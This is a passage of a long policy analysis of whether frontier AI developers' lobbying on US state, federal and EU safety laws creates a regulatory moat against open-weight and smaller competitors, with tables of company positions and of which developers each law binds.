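SB 1047 was OpenAI's best chance yet to use a safety law against open-weight competitors. Meta, the main such competitor, was telling legislators that the bill would hurt it, but OpenAI opposed the bill too, probably because it would have faced the same liability. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, OpenAI evidently expected the rule to cost it more than it would gain from the harm to its rivals.

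Anthropic's position changed as the bill was amended. In a letter of 23 July 2024, it offered support if legislators amended the bill to remove the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had happened, drop a planned state agency for frontier models, and have a developer's safety plan judged by its quality if a catastrophe did occur. The legislature made many of these changes in mid-August. On 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting, among other things, that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

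Anthropic's amendments made the bill lighter for everyone, which is the opposite of what the strong form predicts. The selective form fits a little better, because much of what remained was a duty to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and Anthropic had published one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable documents by May 2024, but Meta published nothing similar until February 2025, so the duty would have meant the most new work for Meta. But writing a plan would cost a company of Meta's size little. Meta's fear was the liability, which Anthropic was content to keep for harm that had actually occurred.

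### The attempt to stop the states

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal relief from the hundreds of state AI bills then pending. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium, and Andreessen Horowitz supported it too. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt and wanted a national transparency standard instead.

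The Senate removed the clause on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had meanwhile estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

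Under the moat theory, the suspicious position is Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws. Fifty different state laws are a nuisance to a company with lawyers in every capital but a serious problem for a company with ten employees, so an incumbent seeking a moat should want states to be free to legislate. Sacks made roughly this complaint. It holds only for laws that cover small companies, however, and the frontier safety laws that Anthropic later supported are aimed at large developers like itself. The companies that wanted the moratorium were asking for no state or federal rules, which can be regulatory capture but does not create a moat.

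### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a transparency law without SB 1047's liability provisions. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and noted that the law would formalise practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed.

OpenAI did not endorse it. In August its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which OpenAI had done. Meta had turned down the EU code a month earlier, so under Lehane's proposal it would have faced paperwork that OpenAI could skip, unless it reached an agreement with Washington. This was a much smaller request than a licence, but it fits the selective form fairly well. Lehane said he wanted to avoid duplicate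 regulation, and that may have been the only motive.

Google left it to its trade groups to oppose SB 53. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, credited it with some thought for start-ups but objected to states regulating model development at all. That objection went beyond protecting start-ups from compliance costs.

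New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier model safety, in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic said he worried that it was too broad and that fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the state assembly, answered that it covered only the largest developers. Clark seems to have misjudged the bill's reach, but a company hoping for a regulatory moat would have had no reason to raise the risk to smaller companies. The AI Alliance, an industry group co-founded by Meta, called the bill unworkable, and Andreessen Horowitz's partners attacked it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it.

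Rebecca Kern, a correspondent at the news service The Capitol Forum, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped to shape the New York and Illinois bills before they passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). For that reason, she expected less industry resistance to a federal bill based on those laws. Supporters of the laws can point out that legislators need to know what a developer can test and report, and that few people outside the companies can tell them, while critics can point out that the companies had ample opportunity to steer the text towards what they already did.

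### Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, which adds a yearly outside audit to the duties in the California and New York laws. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations at Anthropic, said that the bill's requirements mirrored safety testing that leading developers already did voluntarily. Lehane said that OpenAI was pressing other states to pass similar laws. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed the bill. Its chief executive complained that developers would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors", according to a press report reposted on SoylentNews.

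The same report suggested that big companies might gain from requirements that they can easily meet but smaller ones can't. This is almost exactly the selective form of the critique. Fernandez's comment is the best evidence that big companies can easily meet the requirements. The claim that smaller ones can't is weaker, because the report describes a law for the largest AI firms. The rivals it could burden are large companies without an established testing programme, and they can buy one. One of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study, a former congressional staffer, had described the same motive in early 2024. The staffer said a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new compliance spending while forcing "competitors . . . to be operating at that level."

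If the leading developers' practices are good, a law that makes careless competitors adopt them works as intended, and the public can reasonably accept the small advantage it gives the leaders. The danger is that governments never require more than the leaders already do.

### Massachusetts

In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts that was weaker than the one Anthropic had endorsed some weeks before, Axios reported. Unlike the bill OpenAI endorsed, Anthropic's preferred bill required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply.

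The state Senate went further on 24 July, when it passed an economic development package with AI regulations attached, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Leading developers would have to undergo independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The reviewers could look for dangers that the developer's own guidelines ignore and would publish their findings, but the state could not use those findings to halt development. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026).

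OpenAI objected that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks lawmakers had in mind. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, compared Illinois's audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison fairly describes the difference in work. The claim about delay is harder to follow, because the reviews follow a set schedule and cannot stop a release. A delay would have to come from the evaluators' demands on a developer's time, or from the developer's worry about what the evaluators might publish.

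Google sided with OpenAI on this bill. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* described Anthropic as at odds with both companies.

The selective form of the critique explains OpenAI's position better than Anthropic's. OpenAI backed audits that check a company against its own promises and resisted audits in which outsiders choose the questions. Anthropic would be building a moat in Massachusetts only if the reviews hurt its rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. The expense wouldn't have that effect, since Google could pay for the reviews more easily than Anthropic could. Anthropic may expect its models to look safer than its competitors' in published reviews, which would help a company that sells itself on safety, but it would risk the evaluators finding otherwise.

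The bill was still unfinished in mid-November, and a committee of both chambers had until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text (NEPM, *Pre-holiday crunch*, 2026). When Ryan wrote in August, the House had not accepted the AI provisions.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a long discussion draft on AI in June 2026 and introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the trade union federation AFL-CIO attacked its preemption clause, which would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists both the supporters and the critics.

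The bill would impose federal transparency duties and outside audits and, in return, bar new state requirements of the same kind. OpenAI has backed both parts. It supported audits in Illinois, and Lehane has described its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws add up to a national standard before Congress acts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing.

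A company could back regulation that included federal preemption and gain from it without shutting out competitors. If Congress adopted something like the Illinois law and barred states from adding to it, OpenAI would carry a burden it had already accepted, and the Massachusetts reviews could not take effect. Start-ups would also benefit because they would no longer have to keep track of every state legislature, but people who think the Illinois law is too weak would lose out.

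On 19 November, Trahan outlined a new version of the Act that would let stricter state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that she might go ahead without Obernolte now that the Democrats have won both chambers. Because the new version keeps the safety provisions but drops the ceiling on state law, the companies' response will help show which of the two was their reason for supporting the Act.

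### Five positions compared

The table gives each company's position on each bill. "None reported" means that the company has no known public position of its own, though it may have lobbied privately.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lobbied to soften it; signed the 2025 code | Signed the 2025 code | Lobbied to soften it; signed the 2025 code | Refused the 2025 code | None reported |
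| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Against | Sought amendments, then cautiously for | Objected | Against | Against |
| Moratorium on state laws (2025) | Wanted relief from state laws | Against | For, reportedly | For, reportedly | For |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Wanted other commitments to count as compliance | For | Against, through trade groups | Mild approval after signing | Critical |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Welcomed the final version | Worried, then welcomed the final version | None reported | Against, through the AI Alliance | Against |
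| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | For | For | Against, through a trade group | None reported | None reported |
| Senate proposal (Massachusetts, 2026) | Against; prefers Illinois's law | For | Against | None reported | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act (federal, 2026) | Backs its audits and a single national standard | Backs outside audits | Trade group wants state laws overridden | Trade group wants state laws overridden | Wants a light federal law |

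No company in the table lobbied as the strong form of the critique predicts. Anthropic comes nearest, but it weakened SB 1047 before supporting it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later campaigned for the Illinois law, after the bills had lost their liability provisions and come to resemble OpenAI's own practice. Part of the company's shift must also be political, since a company that expects some law will want to choose which one.

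Google's position is the hardest of the five to determine because it so often lets industry associations speak for it. Two of the European experts in Wei and colleagues' study said that the largest members tend to have more control over such associations' decisions. A legislator may mistake an association's position for the agreed view of the whole industry. Chamber of Progress attacked SB 315, for example, while two of the companies the bill would bind most heavily supported it.

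Meta's objections mostly match its interest in publishing model weights, at least up to 2025. Andreessen Horowitz develops no frontier model and would have none of these duties, so the defence that the developers also fought the bills doesn't apply to it. The firm accused others of seeking rules for profit, but its own lobbying against rules may well have been for profit too.

### The money

According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta disclosed about $24 million, but that covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and child safety, so the filings don't show how much went to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most often accused of capturing the government, were small spenders in Washington at the time, but industry as a whole was not. Wei and colleagues cite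 a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them.

The election money is much larger. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is a network built around a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal regulation and opposes the stricter state laws. The network reported raising $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

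Public First, a rival network that wants tighter rules, started some months later. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went on elections. Reuters reported a $20 million donation in July 2026.

By the end of the campaign, Public First had outspent Leading the Future, by more than $63 million to at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These totals may be incomplete, because each network includes a nonprofit, and Leading the Future's can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

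The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Big Tech's coffers had buried him, though his side had nearly twice the money. The campaign against Bores also led OpenAI's employees to protest, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House that November with Public First's help.

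Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave money to a campaign against state regulation in the same year that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. He helped fund the defeat of a state safety law's sponsor. The gifts were his own, and a company is not responsible for everything its president does with his money. Still, a legislator might understandably doubt OpenAI's praise for state safety laws.

Anthropic's spending matches its public positions, so it isn't saying one thing and funding another. But a company would spend this money whether its support for regulation was sincere or limited to rules that benefit it. Public First's choice of candidates is slight evidence of sincerity. One was Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, which mainly addresses discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending, and does nothing to protect Anthropic from an open-weight competitor.

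### Capture through weak rules

Most academic work on regulatory capture in AI focuses on the risk that rules will be too weak, rather than the risk that they will serve as a moat. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared weak rules or none, and only three of the 17 interviews touched on the use of policy to affect competition. Two of those three experts doubted that anyone was thinking about moats. One thought developers had not yet built enough of an AI business to need protecting, and the other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

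The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before any of the American bills described here had come to a vote. The argument about immature businesses is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The argument about billion-dollar training runs has held up better for companies that train their own frontier models, though not for companies that distil somebody else's. Most interviewees did not think that American policy had been captured, but they worried that it could be, above all because companies set the agenda, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Examples included the companies' voluntary safety policies, which one expert said "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". Two years later several states had written versions of those policies into law.

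Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). They count evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques among the practices that companies use in this way. Ng and LeCun also think that companies talk about safety for their own benefit, but they expect too much regulation to follow, while Yew and Judge expect too little. Altman's record gives some support to both views, since he asked for a licensing agency in 2023 and two years later offered OpenAI's own testing instead. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit, which tests a company largely against its own framework, is closer to what Yew and Judge describe than to a ban on competitors.

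Tran and colleagues looked for regulatory capture in comments to federal agencies, where lobbying leaves a public record. Anyone may comment when an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, and one theory holds that companies use this to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The study extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

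Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to information capture theory. They also note that this finding fits poorly with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". Trade associations cited laws and government documents more often than individual companies did, so some of the more heavily documented arguments may reach officials under an association's name.

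The study covers every kind of business that commented, from frontier developers to companies that only use AI, and it leaves out private meetings, congressional testimony and campaign money. It counts what commenters cite and doesn't measure whether officials did what the commenters asked. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules which suggests that officials often don't. It found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

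## Whom do the proposed and enacted rules bind?

The frontier safety laws that American states have enacted apply to almost no small companies. California's SB 53 covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The claim that safety rules hurt small and open competitors is more persuasive as a criticism of the failed bill SB 1047 and of parts of the EU's AI Act, which became law.

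### Six rules compared

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who falls under it | Main duties | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and retrained versions costing over $10 million | Safety plan, shutdown capability, reasonable care against catastrophe, yearly audit | No exemption; the developer answers for cheaply modified copies |
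| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan, model reports, incident reports | Release allowed |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Close to California's | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | Release allowed |
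| SB 315 (Illinois) | Passed in 2026 | The largest frontier developers | Similar duties plus a yearly outside audit | Release allowed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Makers of general-purpose models; heavier duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and copyright policy; above the line, also risk tests, mitigation and incident reports | Less paperwork for free and open models, but no relief above the line |
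| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026; still in committee | Three tiers, starting at 10²⁶ operations | Model and incident reports; higher tiers add a safety plan, audits and licensed assessors | Release allowed, but may require a new report |

The state laws mostly require documents. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A smaller developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model needs no such plan, but it must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. The security section of a large developer's plan has to cover only unreleased weights, so the company can still publish its weights.

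The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence can skip most of the technical documentation if the model is below the EU threshold, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. If the model is above the threshold, the developer has the same duties as OpenAI.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. To count as a large frontier developer, a company and its affiliates must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

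Since these are three-year totals, the middle tier starts at an average of about $17 million in revenue a year, far below California's $500 million. The spending condition, however, keeps ordinary start-ups out. A compliance bill of $10 million a year would equal more than half the revenue of a company that had just entered the middle tier, but only 3 percent of its AI spending. Such a company relies on investors' money, so the share of spending is a better measure of whether it could afford the bill.

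Developers in the lowest tier would publish a report on each new model, covering such things as its intended uses and any risk assessments, and notify the Commerce Department of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those in the middle tier would also need a safety plan and a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it, and would have to register and pay a fee. Those in the top tier would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether the plan itself is good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

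The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a test of marginal risk. A developer need not count weapons information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Meta could therefore defend a release by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a DeepSeek model provides it.

Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill covers only a "handful of companies", not start-ups, according to a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office. He is right about the upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no revenue or spending condition, so it would include a start-up that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

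The bill has not moved far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and a referral to two House committees on 23 July. Trahan had not published her revised text by the end of November. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, and the next Congress would have to start again. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), thought that divided government left the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

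### Five developers

The most common kind of AI start-up builds a product on somebody else's model. It doesn't train models using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, and under the European Commission's guidelines it takes on the duties of a general-purpose model developer only if it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

The American texts are less clear about companies that modify models. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning by a developer. Suppose Meta publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a ten-person company retrains it for $5,000. A hostile reader could say that the company now has a frontier model, since the total exceeds the threshold. The more natural reading is that Meta, not the company, trained the frontier model. But the FRONTIER Act's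 maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day for every tier, so a small company would prefer not to rely on that reading. A sentence limiting the total to a developer's own computing would remove the ambiguity.

The rules could also bind start-ups that train their own frontier models. Reflection AI, an American company, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight ones. If it used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, it would at first owe California and the federal government little more than reports. It would enter the FRONTIER Act's middle tier after spending $1 billion and earning $50 million within three years, and a company that has spent that much can pay an auditor.

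For a university group, the price of computing is a much bigger barrier than any of these laws. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of 2024, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. Even if a donor paid for the training run, a large university would stay out of the upper tiers, because it earns far more than $50 million but would not spend $1 billion on AI in three years. The EU's Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A university that released a general-purpose model to the public would probably have to complete the lighter European paperwork.

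Mistral is the best example of a smaller open-weight developer that an enacted law binds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Mistral Large 2 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is a fifth of the American threshold but twice the European one, so Mistral is presumed to owe the same testing, risk mitigation and incident reports as OpenAI, though it has a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue. It signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, which suggests that it expected to be able to comply. In the United States, a Mistral model above 10²⁶ operations would put the company in the FRONTIER Act's lowest or middle tier, depending on its spending.

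Meta can afford to comply with every duty in the table. Meta says that training Llama 3.1, its largest open model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have covered it. The EU's open-source exemption would not have applied, because the model exceeds the EU's threshold. At its current spending, Meta will almost certainly train a model above 10²⁶ operations, and would then fall under SB 53's full duties and the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

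Almost none of the rules cover the model that made DeepSeek famous. Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Newer Chinese models are bigger, and some may well have crossed 10²⁵ or even 10²⁶. If Alibaba's Qwen models have, the company's revenue from online shopping would put it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A Chinese company could write the required reports, but if it refused and had no American assets, the Justice Department would have trouble collecting a fine.

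| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Could it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up using others' models | Probably exempt | Usually exempt | Probably exempt | Little to comply with |
| Start-up training above 10²⁶ | Lighter duties | Heavier duties if it releases in the EU | Lowest tier, later the middle | Yes |
| University group | Exempt in practice | Exempt for pure research | Exempt in practice | Little to comply with |
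| Mistral | Exempt below 10²⁶ | Heavier duties | Exempt below 10²⁶ | Yes, at some cost |
| Meta | Full duties above 10²⁶ | Heavier duties | Top tier above 10²⁶ | Yes |
| DeepSeek (V3) | Exempt | Lighter duties | Exempt | Yes, but hard to compel |

The threshold also creates a problem for the safety case, because the cheap Chinese models that worry the frontier developers commercially are among the most likely to fall below it, as are models that a rival makes by distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included models that cost more than $5 million to distil from a frontier model, but California's law has no such clause. These thresholds are therefore poorly suited to hurting DeepSeek, if that was the frontier developers' aim.

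### Shutdown and modified copies

The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed would have required a developer to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before it started training a model. This duty covered only training and the copies that the developer itself controlled, so an open-weight developer could have met it. Opponents objected to the shutdown duty most loudly, because no open-weight developer could promise to shut down downloaded copies. Their objection was valid for the early drafts but not for the final bill.

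The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. It would apply to a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer that gives its model away would rarely earn that much from it, so the bill would bind almost only developers of closed models. A cloud company that earned $500 million by hosting an open model might also be covered, but it could shut down its own service.

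SB 1047's treatment of modified models was a much better ground for complaint. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor any derivatives caused or materially enabled a catastrophe, such as an attack with a mass-casualty weapon. A retrained copy would have remained the original developer's responsibility until someone spent more than $10 million retraining it. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less, so Meta, which releases its weights, would have been responsible for what almost anyone did to them, while OpenAI, which keeps its weights private, would not have faced that risk.

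Supporters could reply that the bill required reasonable care rather than perfect safety, and that it excluded harm from information the public could easily find elsewhere. A developer whose model could not give useful help with weapons had little to fear. That is a good answer for most models, but if a model could help somebody build a weapon, reasonable care might have meant not publishing it. The bill would then have favoured closed developers, but only where publishing the weights was dangerous. The difficulty for Meta was that it would have had to judge the danger in advance, with a court reviewing that judgement after a disaster.

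None of the enacted state laws contains this liability. The FRONTIER Act would bring back part of the problem by letting the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover any modified version of the model and any model later trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with the developer.

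The bill defines deployment as making a model available to others, so if an open-weight developer stopped distributing a suspended model, old copies running on other people's machines probably wouldn't count as a violation by the developer. Because penalties could reach $10 million a day, such a developer would want the bill to make that explicit. It is also unclear whether a cloud company that downloaded the weights on its own would be acting together with the developer by continuing to host them. If not, the suspension order would do little about the danger.

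### Thresholds that move

Critics of SB 1047 also feared that a state agency would lower the threshold after the bill passed. The agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million cost condition was in the statute, so a lower computing threshold would not have covered a start-up that spent $20 million. The objection does apply in Europe, where the European Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold and can also assign the heavier duties to a particular model below it if it judges the model capable enough.

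Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers, but if better methods let a company train a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

Ball's warning that fixed computing thresholds would eventually cover smaller companies also applies here. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, the $140 million training run would cost about $24 million after five years and $4 million after ten. SB 1047's cost condition would have excluded companies with models this cheap, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no such condition for their lowest tiers.

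They answer that the lowest tier has only light duties and that the heavier duties depend on money. The FRONTIER Act also requires officials to review the thresholds every two years and to consider, among other things, whether training has become cheaper. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the legislature each year. Both safeguards work only if somebody acts on the review. A legislature could avoid relying on that by adding a cost condition to every tier.

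### Too few assessors

The FRONTIER Act's top tier depends on federally licensed assessors, a profession that barely exists. Assessors must be independent of the AI industry, but most people who know how to test a frontier model work in it or have recently left. If only two or three organisations qualify, they can charge what they like, and a newcomer may have to wait behind OpenAI and Google to be assessed.

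The bill partly addresses this. The duty starts a year after the department first licenses an assessor with the capacity to take a client, so no company would break the law simply because no assessor existed. The government's auditors would also report every year on barriers to entering the profession. But one assessor with room for one client would start the one-year period for the whole top tier, and a company that first qualifies later would get only 90 days to hire one. The existing leaders would have had longer to prepare, but no company faces the duty until it reaches $5 billion in revenue, and a challenger of that size is not easy to push out of the market.

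A shortage of auditors might hurt the middle tier more than the top tier. The middle tier's yearly audits begin one year after the law passes, whether or not enough auditors exist. These auditors don't need a licence, but they need proven competence and staff who understand the safety of frontier models. The largest developers could hire the best auditors first. Tying the middle tier's deadline to the supply of auditors, as the bill does for the top tier, would remove most of the risk.

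The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted its auditing provisions clarified, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. It also asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The preemption clause has no such delay, but the safety plan is not due for a year and the first assessment is due later still. During that time, the leading developers and their rivals might all have fewer duties than before, which would be weak regulation rather than a moat.

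The heaviest duties would fall on the companies the critics accuse, which is a difficulty for all of their objections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier and would have to open their records to assessors and report on models they use only internally. A small competitor would have to publish a model report. Meta is the only large publisher of open weights that would have the same duties as the top-tier companies, and it is many times richer than Anthropic. These duties could still help OpenAI and Anthropic against a company growing into the top tier, but that advantage is much narrower than the one LeCun and Ng describe.

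### What became law

The rules that would have hurt open-weight developers most have largely failed to pass. No state has enacted a duty to recall published weights or liability for other people's modifications. Even modest bills can fail. Utah's HB 286, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

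No American law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from building or operating a frontier model without first filing a statement of who owns it and paying a fee, but officials would have no power to reject the statement. The only licences in the bill are for assessors, who could not block a release even if they found a safety plan inadequate. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then issue an emergency order.

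In January 2025 the Biden administration published export controls that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The rule exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a licensing law. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticised the use of legally doubtful powers, not designed for such systems, against a frontier company without due process. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, and would give the developer a hearing and access to the courts. This would greatly benefit Anthropic and OpenAI without disadvantaging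 their rivals, who would have the same protection.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's proposed wide-ranging AI bill comes closer to a licence. It has a section on an "obligation to participate", followed by one on a federal evaluation programme for advanced AI. If developers had to take part before releasing a model, the programme would amount to prior approval. Congress has not passed the bill.

### How far behind are open models?

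If the rules had created a moat, open-weight models should be falling further behind closed ones, or at least have stopped catching up. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Some of the apparent gain may come from the change in method, but the estimates give no sign of a widening gap.

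Neither estimate can measure the effect of the American laws, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the RAISE Act had not taken effect by December. More recently, Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models, but ChinaTalk still put Chinese developers months behind. ChinaTalk's estimate isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because it compares countries and includes the effect of American chip controls.

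The size of the gap is also an imperfect test. Open models could fall behind because their developers ran short of chips, or because companies such as Meta kept their best models to themselves. Open models could also keep pace and still lose customers who preferred an audited supplier, just as small vendors lost customers after the GDPR. That kind of moat would show up in sales before benchmarks. OpenRouter's rankings, which Chinese models led in October 2026, show no sign of one, but its users are mostly software developers, who may care less about audits than hospitals do.

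## Do outside tests support the warnings about weapons and cyberattacks?

Outside tests support frontier developers' warnings about hacking much better than their warnings about biological weapons. In 2026, British government testers watched AI models take over simulated company networks without human help. The only large laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners do biology found no significant benefit, but it was too small to rule out an important one, and its participants used models from mid-2025.

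### Measuring uplift

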